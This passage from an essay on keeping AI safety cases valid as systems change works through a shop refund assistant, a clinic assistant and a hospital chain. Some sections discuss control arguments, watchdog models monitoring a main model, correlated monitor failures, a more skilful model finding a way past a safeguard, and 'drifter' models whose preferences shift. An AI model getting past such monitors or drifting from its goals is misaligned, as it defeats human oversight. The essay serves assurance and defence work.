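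Clymer and colleagues write about catastrophes, but their types of argument also apply to a leaked address. In January the shop could have argued that the model can't disclose another customer's address because it never receives one. This is a weaker kind of inability than Clymer and colleagues have in mind, because it depends on how the shop set up the assistant. The shop could instead have pointed to a filter that compares every address in a reply with the one on the customer's account. Or it could have argued that the model receives other customers' addresses but doesn't disclose them.

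### Three arguments and seven changes

Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even as systems "learn or are modified", but don't discuss each form of change separately. The entries below are inferences from their definitions and from the experiments on each form.

| Form of change | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online weight updates | Holds only with a wide margin and continuous testing | Fixed rules hold; filters that judge meaning need new tests | Tests go out of date with each update |
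| Periodic retraining | Needs new tests, unless the margin is wide | Same as for online updates | Needs new tests for each version |
| Adapter swap | Often holds, if testers tried fine-tuning and the new data teaches no dangerous skill | Same as for online updates | Needs new tests |
| Index update | Usually holds for skills; fails for facts that the documents supply | Holds, if the safeguard checks replies and actions | Needs tests with the documents in place |
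| Persistent memory | Same as for an index; can also fail if notes become tools | Holds, unless the system can edit the safeguard | Needs tests with old, full memories |
| Test-time training with a reset | Holds, if the tests included the update rule | Fixed rules hold; other filters need tests with the update rule | Holds, if the tests included the update rule |
| In-context learning | Holds, if testers gave the model enough help in its input | Holds, if testers tried hard to get past the safeguard | Holds for inputs like those in the tests |

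If the old tickets contained addresses, the shop's inability argument failed in March. A new tool, such as an order lookup that accepts any order number, can also defeat it. Neither change affects a hardware limit. If the assistant's computer has no connection to the payment system, no document or note will let the assistant pay a refund.

An inability argument can often survive the addition of an adapter, because the standard test already includes fine-tuning. Testers train the model on demonstrations of a safe stand-in for the dangerous task and check whether it still fails. If it still fails, an adapter trained on support tickets is unlikely to give it the dangerous ability. Online learning is harder to rule out as a source of that ability. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't help someone make a biological weapon until it has trained on hundreds of conversations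 with biology professors.

They recommend showing a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task. The margin has to allow for better harnesses as well as better weights. A revised harness and a written skill raised GPT-5.4-nano's score on the spreadsheet test described earlier by 47.7 percentage points, so a 30-point margin on a similar test of a dangerous capability might not have been enough.

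### Why control survives a change of character

A control argument assumes that the model, or its user, is already looking for the best way to cause harm. An adapter that makes the model less honest doesn't affect the argument, because the testers never relied on the model's honesty. But an adapter that makes the model more skilful can defeat it, since the model may then find a way past the safeguard. An argument based on the model's trustworthiness can survive a rise in ability, but a small change in the model's inclinations can defeat it.

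Some limits hold whichever change the system makes. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes an underwater vehicle that adjusts its own speed and sensors. If it can't find an acceptable configuration within two seconds of a change in its sensors, it must stop. If its top speed were 3 metres per second, it would travel at most 6 metres in that time. That bound depends on the timer and the motor, so it holds whichever configurations the software tried. The refund assistant could have a similar rule that sends every refund to staff when a check doesn't finish.

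A control argument is less secure when the safeguard is itself a model. Clymer and colleagues point out that the developer then needs a trustworthiness argument for the "watchdog" model that monitors the main one. Suppose two watchdogs each miss 1% of harmful replies. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same reply in 0.01% of cases. If the provider then retrains both on the same data and they come to make identical mistakes, that rate rises a hundredfold, to 1%. Testing the watchdogs separately would not reveal the change, because each still misses 1% of harmful replies.

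Trustworthiness arguments are particularly hard to make for systems with memory or online learning. Clymer and colleagues call systems whose preferences change slowly "drifters", and warn that a brief evaluation may miss the change. They suggest letting systems run for gradually longer periods and watching for a rise in violations. This would work well if each shopper has a separate memory, because problems should appear in a few accounts first. It would work less well if all shoppers share a memory, because one bad note could affect every conversation at once.

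Control and trustworthiness arguments also require the developer to keep the weights secure. The developer of an open model can't do this, so it can only use inability arguments. These were once enough for some of the gravest risks. AISI, the UK government's AI safety institute, wrote in its early plans for safety case research that models of the time lacked the capabilities for harms such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on control, and later on trustworthiness, as models become more powerful. If they are right, developers will increasingly depend on the kind of argument that updates most easily undermine.

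### What a clean test supports

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with the assistant and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

With 3,000 clean tests, the testers can support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With 300, they can support only 1%.

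Frequent updates therefore weaken the bound that testing can support. Suppose a provider can run 300 tests a day. A version that stays in use for ten days accumulates 3,000 tests, but if a new version appears every day, each gets only 300. For a service with 10,000 conversations a day, the bound from 3,000 tests is consistent with up to 10 failures a day, and the bound from 300 tests with up to 100.

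Even these figures assume that the test conversations resemble what customers write. Three thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Testers can also miss rare failures that customers later encounter, because customers usually send far more messages than testers do. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

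### Adding up tests across versions

It is tempting to add the ten daily results together and claim 3,000 clean tests for today's version. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the failure rates of the ten versions. The chance that all of them pass is roughly

> e^(−300 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀))

If none of the 3,000 tests finds a failure, the failure rates of the ten versions add up to at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Their average is therefore at most about 0.1%, but today's version alone could have a rate of about 1%. A version with a failure rate of 0.5% would still pass all 300 of its tests about 22% of the time.

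To apply the 0.1% bound to today's version, the provider has to assume that this version fails no more often than the ten did on average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) rejects this kind of assumption as a default. It acknowledges that models may change too quickly for some uses to be practical, but that doesn't make evidence about an earlier model apply to the current one. The provider can often reuse its test questions and scoring rules, because the update didn't change them, but it needs new answers from today's version.

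One way to justify the assumption is to show that the result never depended on the part that changed. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) distinguishes a theorem about a whole family of cases from a measurement of one member. The theorem applies to a new member once someone has checked that it belongs to the family, whereas the measurement has to be repeated. For example, a proof that the shop's filter removes every listed address from any text would apply to any model's replies, but a leak rate measured on one model would have to be measured again for another.

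Another way is to compare the versions directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer and when it should pass a request to someone else, defines behavioural drift as

> D = the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are categories such as answering, declining, escalating or authorising an action. *RADE* uses D to find requests that need inspection, but it can also help to justify reusing old tests. If the outcome alone determines whether a request was a failure, every new failure must come from a request on which the two versions differ:

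> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + D

Suppose the old version passed 3,000 tests, and the two versions then agree on 3,000 requests. We can be at least 90% confident that the old failure rate and D are each at most 0.1%, and therefore that the new failure rate is at most 0.2%. Software can compare outcomes automatically, which helps if people have to judge each failure. But each update adds another 0.1 percentage points to the bound. After ten updates it is 1.1%, slightly worse than the 1% bound from passing 300 fresh tests. As with Cursor's frequent releases, the remedy is to compare each new version with the one originally assessed.

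*RADE* acknowledges that the measure also misses changes in the content of answers. If both versions answer a question but only the new one includes somebody's address, the outcome is "answer" both times and D doesn't change. The provider would have to check the content separately. If answers are sampled randomly, it would also need to measure how often the same version gives different outcomes for the same question.

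### Finding the evidence that a change affects

A large safety case can contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, so redoing all of it after each change may be impractical. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes arranging the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Engineers tag each piece with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive". When something changes, they search for the relevant tags, and the software highlights the pieces to check.

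One example is a factory vehicle that uses a camera to brake for obstacles. If it brakes for an object that isn't there, it could be hit from behind. The safety case treats this as harmless, assuming that whatever follows stays far enough back to stop. Suppose the following vehicles slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and a new factory doubles their speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. Their braking distance rises from 0.5 to 2 metres, so staying 1 metre back is no longer enough. Because the assumption is a formula, software can recalculate it without a new road test.

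If every piece of evidence survives the change, the engineers only update the numbers in the safety case. If some evidence fails, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. A change to what the model does may require rewriting the argument. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype and tried it on the factory example, but they don't report how often it found the right evidence. They acknowledge that gaps in the argument may require repeating some tests even when the evidence seems intact.

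The system also needs a record of which versions each check covered. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends marking a check as stale when a component it depends on changes. Some dependencies are easy to overlook. Suppose a robot's software expresses speed as a fraction of a maximum, and a safety rule limits that fraction to 0.5. If an update raises the maximum from 2 to 3 metres per second, the real limit rises from 1 to 1.5 metres per second, even though the rule has not changed. The recommendation comes from a review of past failures, and nobody has yet tested it over several generations of a robot that revises itself.

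### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case also updates the evidence while the system is in use. For the underwater vehicle, engineers write part of the case before launch, and software generates the remaining evidence each time the vehicle chooses a new configuration. Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on proof-of-concept versions of the vehicle and of a currency-trading system. The method suits systems with parts that engineers can model mathematically, such as sensors with known energy use, but there is no comparable model of how an adapter affects honesty.

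In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) separate the written argument from a running measure of confidence in it. Their software, tested in a flight simulator, calculates the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within two metres of the centre of the runway. If the probability is low, the system could intervene at once. They would revise the written argument only between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. They left the argument's use in dynamic updates to future work.

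Lee and colleagues describe a system for frontier AI, by Cârlan and colleagues (2024), that links a safety case's claims to live measurements and partly automates revising the case. Its demonstration used a cyber-related template. The shop could link its claim about wrong refunds to a daily count of refunds that staff later reversed. But the measurement has to detect the harm, and a count of customer complaints would miss an address leak that neither customer noticed.

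### Evidence that is valid but doesn't apply

The distinction that Shajari draws between valid and applicable evidence can be written as two conditions on a piece of evidence, *e*, at time *t*:

> usable(e, t) = valid(e, t) AND applicable(e, X_t)

X_t is the current state of the system and its surroundings. Keeping the conditions separate allows old evidence to become useful again. If the shop detaches the May adapter, the January tests of the model may apply again without being repeated, provided everything else they depended on is as it was in January. Evidence that had expired or came from a faulty test would remain unusable.

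Shajari records these dependencies as a graph. In one example, an evaluation depends on a particular model, a claim about the model depends on the evaluation, and permission to trade depends on the claim. If the model is replaced, the evaluation is flagged for review, but the claim doesn't automatically fail, because other evidence may still support it. Shajari tested a prototype in simulated trading scenarios by replacing a model, changing market conditions, and making changes that should have had no effect. The tests did not include online learning, so they are weak evidence about systems that keep changing their own weights.

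All of these methods work only if someone has declared the right dependencies. Suppose the shop records that its privacy tests depend on the weights, the system prompt and the index, but leaves out the serving software. If the provider then introduces a compiler fault like the one at Anthropic in 2025, a search for affected evidence finds nothing, so the privacy tests still appear to apply. Shajari treats incomplete dependencies as an open research problem.

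The shop can partly guard against this by running a small, fixed set of tests after every change, including changes that supposedly affect nothing. If more answers are wrong than random variation would explain, the graph is probably missing a connection. With 300 independent tests, the shop would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate were 1%, but only about a 26% chance if it were 0.1%.

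## Where can the boundary of an assessment be drawn?

A dependency record covers only what the assessors thought to list, which depends on where they drew the boundary of the assessment. They could draw it around the weights alone, the full configuration, the system with a range of later changes, or the permissions that the system holds. Whether a change requires a new assessment can depend on which boundary they chose.

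Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages, and a nurse takes over the difficult ones. Its log for one month has eight entries:

1. The vendor moved the assistant to a newer base model.
2. A contractor attached a new adapter, which it had trained on the clinic's old letters.
3. The pharmacist replaced the prescribing guidelines in the retrieval index with this year's edition.
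4. The assistant's memory grew by 3,000 notes about patients.
5. The practice manager added a line to the system prompt asking for replies under 100 words.
6. The vendor connected a tool that lets the assistant order repeat prescriptions.
7. The practice manager lowered a filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. The filter scores how safe each reply looks, from 0 to 1, and sends replies below the threshold to the nurse. More replies now reach patients unread.
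8. The cloud company that runs the model updated its serving software.

### The weights alone

An assessment can cover the model's weights alone. The weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can check its hash to confirm that it is the version that was assessed. This boundary works best for the developer of an open model, who can't know what other people will build around it. It also suits the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, if the testers tried to draw that ability out with good harnesses and fine-tuning.

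The boundary is easy to check, but it limits what the assessment can show. The clinic might learn that the model knows little about nerve agents, but it would not learn whether the assistant finds the right antibiotic dose in the clinic's own guidelines.

An assessment of the model alone misses everything around it. In their survey of agents that operate computers, Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. When the vendor connected the prescription tool, "order 28 tablets" changed from a line of text to a prescription, although the model's weights stayed the same.

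### The full versioned configuration

An assessment can cover a whole set of system components. The assessor gives the set a version number, and the test results apply to that version. For a language-model service, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the weights, system prompts, decoding, retrieval, filters, caching (the reuse of stored results) and routing. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) also includes tools, permissions, memory and workflow.

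This boundary works best when one organisation controls every part, changes are rare and mistakes are serious. It would suit a dose calculator that runs on a hospital's own server and changes twice a year. For the clinic's assistant, it would require too much work. If a full assessment takes ten working days, the eight changes made in a month would need 80 working days, or about four months of work. Strictly speaking, every new memory note also creates a new version.

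Srivastava proposes recording the configuration, expiry date and dependencies of each piece of evidence, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Suppose three of the clinic's changes still need a full assessment and the other five need a one-day retest. The total falls to 35 days, still longer than a month. The clinic could make the three large changes together and assess them once, for a total of 15 days, but if the assistant then failed, staff wouldn't know which change was responsible. Srivastava demonstrates the method only on an invented refund agent and acknowledges that nobody has validated it in practice.

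Even a complete configuration leaves out who the patients are and what counts as a correct answer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* treats changes in these as separate reasons why an assessment may stop applying. In flu season, for example, many more messages may come from parents of small children, so last summer's test questions become a poor sample. And if this year's guidelines halve a dose, the assistant could repeat an answer that passed the old test but is now wrong.

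### The system with a pre-assessed range of change

The clinic could also have some changes examined in advance, much as a device maker does with a predetermined change control plan. Suppose its last assessment accepted the following:

- new editions of the national guidelines, if the assistant then passes 200 dosage questions
- up to 50 memory notes per patient
- prompt edits about tone and length, after a short retest
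- filter thresholds from 0.85 to 0.95
- serving updates, if the error rate on a fixed set of questions stays the same.

This works best for changes that recur in a known form. The clinic knows that new guidelines will arrive every year, so it can test in advance how the assistant performs when one past edition replaces another.

Most of the effort comes at the start. Testing every combination of three thresholds, four memory sizes and two prompt styles means testing 24 versions, which takes 7,200 conversations at 300 per version. Adding three editions of the guidelines triples that to 21,600. In practice an assessor would test a sample of the combinations, leaving the rest untested, along with any changes that nobody imagined.

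Deciding what belongs outside the range is also hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, proposes that every certificate name the conditions it rests on and the changes that would require a new evaluation. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, suggests that minor changes may need only targeted tests, whereas changes to a robot's physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation of the system. Under this rough rule, the clinic's prescription tool would fall into the more serious group even though the model is the same.

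### Permissions that shrink when evidence lapses

Shajari's preprint of November 2026 ties the assessment to what an agent may do. The scheme works like this:

1. The owner sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. The software refuses any consequential action that isn't on the list.
2. The owner or an assessor records which evidence supports each claim about the agent, and under what conditions that evidence applies.
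3. When something changes, the software rechecks the evidence that depends on it.
4. The owner's policy turns the claims that still have support into current permissions, which never exceed the ceiling. They include spending limits, the need for human approval, and whether the agent acts for real or only in simulation.
5. If the evidence applies again, the software can restore the permissions.

Shajari tested a prototype in one domain, using an open-source trading program and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000 without human approval. In the main test, the agent stayed the same and the evidence from its evaluation was still valid, but the market moved from normal conditions into ones that the evidence didn't cover. The software cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, so the agent could only propose practice orders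 for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the permissions.

Five smaller tests used the same trading set-up. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's permissions, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. In another test, two owners with different policies lost the same evidence. The cautious owner's agent had to stop live trading, but the more tolerant owner's agent could continue with a $5,000 limit. The scheme therefore can't protect anyone from a careless policy. In the remaining two tests, the software refused actions outside the ceiling and, as described earlier, rejected an order whose approval was out of date.

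The clinic benefits because the assistant could still answer questions about opening hours while its permission to discuss doses is suspended. Suspending permissions works best when every dangerous action passes through a gate that the agent can't alter. But somebody has to do the suspended work. If the assistant answers 400 messages a day and a quarter of them concern doses, the nurse would have to answer 100 extra messages a day under the new guidelines until the retest is finished. An attacker could also create false alarms to keep the permissions low. Shajari discusses this risk but hasn't tested any defences against it.

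The scheme's main weakness is that the old permissions stay in force when nobody observes a change. The tests can't show how often this would happen, since Shajari fed each change directly to the software. Shajari also designed both the scheme and the tests, has patent applications pending on related ideas, and didn't compare the prototype with existing systems that recheck permissions continuously. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as intended in a simulation, but not that it would make a clinic's assistant safer.

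### The clinic's eight changes

The table applies all four boundaries to the clinic's log. The configuration column uses Srivastava's proportional approach, since a strict reading would require a new assessment in every row. The permissions column assumes a cautious policy.

| Change | Weights | Configuration | Range of change | Permissions | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model upgrade | New assessment | New assessment | New assessment | New assessment; nurse approves all replies meanwhile | Vendor |
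| New adapter | New assessment, if the hash includes adapters | New assessment | New assessment | New assessment; nurse approves all replies meanwhile | Contractor and clinic |
| Guidelines replaced | No action | Limited retest | Limited retest | Limited retest; nurse answers dosage questions meanwhile | Pharmacist |
| Memory grown | No action | Limited retest | No action, up to 50 notes per patient | Limited retest, if the tests used smaller memories | Nobody, unless software counts the notes |
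| System prompt edited | No action | Limited retest | Limited retest | Limited retest | Practice manager |
| Tool added | No action | New assessment | New assessment | New assessment; tool stays blocked meanwhile | Vendor and clinic |
| Filter threshold lowered | No action | Limited retest | New assessment, because 0.8 is outside the range | Limited retest; nurse still reads replies below 0.9 meanwhile | Practice manager |
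| Serving software updated | No action | Limited retest | Limited retest | Limited retest | Cloud company |

A boundary drawn around the weights works worst when the prescription tool is added. The tool gives the assistant a new way to harm patients, but an assessor who looked only at the weights would do nothing. Shajari's scheme handles this change best, because it blocks the tool until someone adds it to the ceiling and tests it.

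For the filter, the result is stricter under the range of change than under the full configuration, because the clinic set a limit in advance and then crossed it. A retest would still be fairly easy. Suppose the filter sent the nurse 40 replies a day at the old threshold and sends 15 at the new one. The nurse could keep reading the other 25 a day for 12 days, or 300 replies in total. If none of them is harmful, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such replies are.

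The serving update requires a retest under three of the boundaries, but the clinic may never hear about it. A boundary that includes serving software is of little use unless the clinic can detect changes to that software, for example by running a fixed set of questions every night.

Testing each change separately can also miss failures that several changes cause together. Eight changes form 28 pairs and many larger combinations. Suppose the new guidelines add a warning about kidney disease to a common drug. The 100-word limit leads the assistant to omit the warning, an old memory note reads "tolerates the usual dose", and the lower threshold lets the reply through. Each of the four changes might have passed its own retest. The clinic should therefore test the whole assistant at the end of the month, whichever boundary it uses.

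An assessor can combine several boundaries. It could hash the weights where it has access to them, accept guidelines and memory notes within a tested range, and use shrinking permissions only for prescriptions.

### When one system feeds another

All four boundaries so far surround a single system. In CERRE's hospital example, the surgical-risk model and ward alarm described earlier belong to a chain of four systems, each from a different vendor and each with its own conformity assessment:

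- System A, the surgical-risk model, estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery or having a major complication.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C is the ward alarm, which reacts sooner for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, using C's estimates.

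A's vendor had declared the recalibration in advance, so the update by itself is probably not a substantial modification. But it affects both B and C, which now receive scores that may be outside the range their makers validated.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that C counts a patient as high-risk if A's score is above 10%. It raises the alarm at a heart rate of 110 for those patients and 130 for everyone else. The old version of A gave an 80-year-old a score of 12%, so a heart rate of 120 set off the alarm. The new version gives her a more accurate score of 8%, so the same heart rate no longer sets it off. C's makers chose the 10% cut-off using the old scores. The mistake could then spread to D, which might plan to discharge her too early.

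A's permitted update passes its checks. B and C also pass theirs, because their weights and settings haven't changed. The assessments of B and C would catch the problem only if they listed A's version as a dependency.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests looking at the interface contract, the agreement about what one component passes to another. If an update keeps the contract, it may be enough to recheck the component that changed, but an update that breaks it may cause several claims about later components to fail. A contract that only requires "a percentage from 0 to 100" would miss the hospital's problem, so it would also have to cover how the scores are distributed. If the share of patients above 10% fell from 20% to 12%, for instance, C's vendor could then get a warning before the update went live. Researchers still have to work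 out general rules for deciding which claims such a change affects.

EU guidance may also start to treat linked AI systems as one system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk do this when the systems have a combined purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, such as one program that summarises job applications and another that ranks the summaries.

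The draft view makes sense, but it would do little for the hospital because it concerns classification, and all four of the hospital's systems are already classified as high-risk. In June, CERRE still considered it unclear where in such a chain a substantial modification takes place, and how the providers and the operator should share responsibility. The hospital is best placed to test the chain because it connected the systems. It could run the records of 500 past patients through all four systems, once with the old version of A and once with the new one, then have doctors review every alarm that changed. To do this before the update goes live, it would need early access to the new version from A's vendor.

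### Who can describe the whole system?

Knowledge of the clinic's assistant is also divided, so no one can describe the whole system as it was when it answered a particular message. The developer knows how it trained the base model, but may not know that the clinic exists. The cloud company knows which serving software is running. The vendor knows the harness and tools, and the contractor has the adapter's training data. Staff can read the guidelines and the system prompt. Patients could tell whether the notes about them are true, but may never see them.

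EU law requires some of these parties to share information about high-risk systems. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, if a company takes over as provider after a substantial modification, the original provider must give it technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the suppliers of their models, tools and other components. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

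The duties are weaker in the other direction. CERRE finds that a company that modifies someone else's system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. The provider might therefore keep publishing a list of known problems that omits those caused by its customers' changes.

Long supply chains make this harder. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a provider may be unable to identify all its upstream suppliers, let alone sign contracts with them. It suggests passing information along existing contracts and giving the most sensitive material only to regulators. This is realistic but slow. If the cloud company takes a week to tell the vendor about a serving update and the vendor takes another week to tell the clinic, the assistant will have answered 5,600 messages since the update by the time the clinic hears of it.

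### What records can and can't establish

Three kinds of record would help: a list of every component and its version, hashes of the files, and a change log that gives the time of each change, who made it and why. Lee and colleagues want software to link new evidence to earlier versions automatically. This is sensible because a busy practice manager may not log the addition of one line to a prompt. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, describes a tool that produces a dated assurance record with each patch.

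*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a register that ties each claim to the configuration behind it. A reviewer can then check whether the claim held for the whole period in which people relied on it. Suppose the clinic's guidelines changed on the 9th, a patient received a harmful dosage answer on the 10th, and the assistant passed its dosage retest on the 12th. The register would show that no current test supported the assistant's dosage answers on the 10th. The paper also recommends recording how strong the evidence is and what it leaves out, without combining these into a single score.

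These records have limits:

- A component list can't show that it is complete, because the clinic can list only the parts it knows about.
- Different hashes don't show whether a difference matters. Correcting a comma in the guidelines changes the hash, and so does deleting the word "not" from "do not exceed four tablets".
- A matching hash shows which file was in storage, but a request may have gone to another server, as happened to some of Anthropic's users in 2025.
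- A change log shows what happened before a harmful reply, but not what caused it. For that, staff would have to restore the old configuration and try changing one part at a time.

Privacy also limits the records, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct every answer would contain patients' messages and the assistant's notes about their health. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* advises keeping only the minimum evidence needed for later checks and deleting records likely to expose private information. If the clinic deletes a patient's notes but keeps their hashes, it can later confirm whether a surviving copy is genuine, but without a copy it can't find out what the assistant had read about her before it replied.
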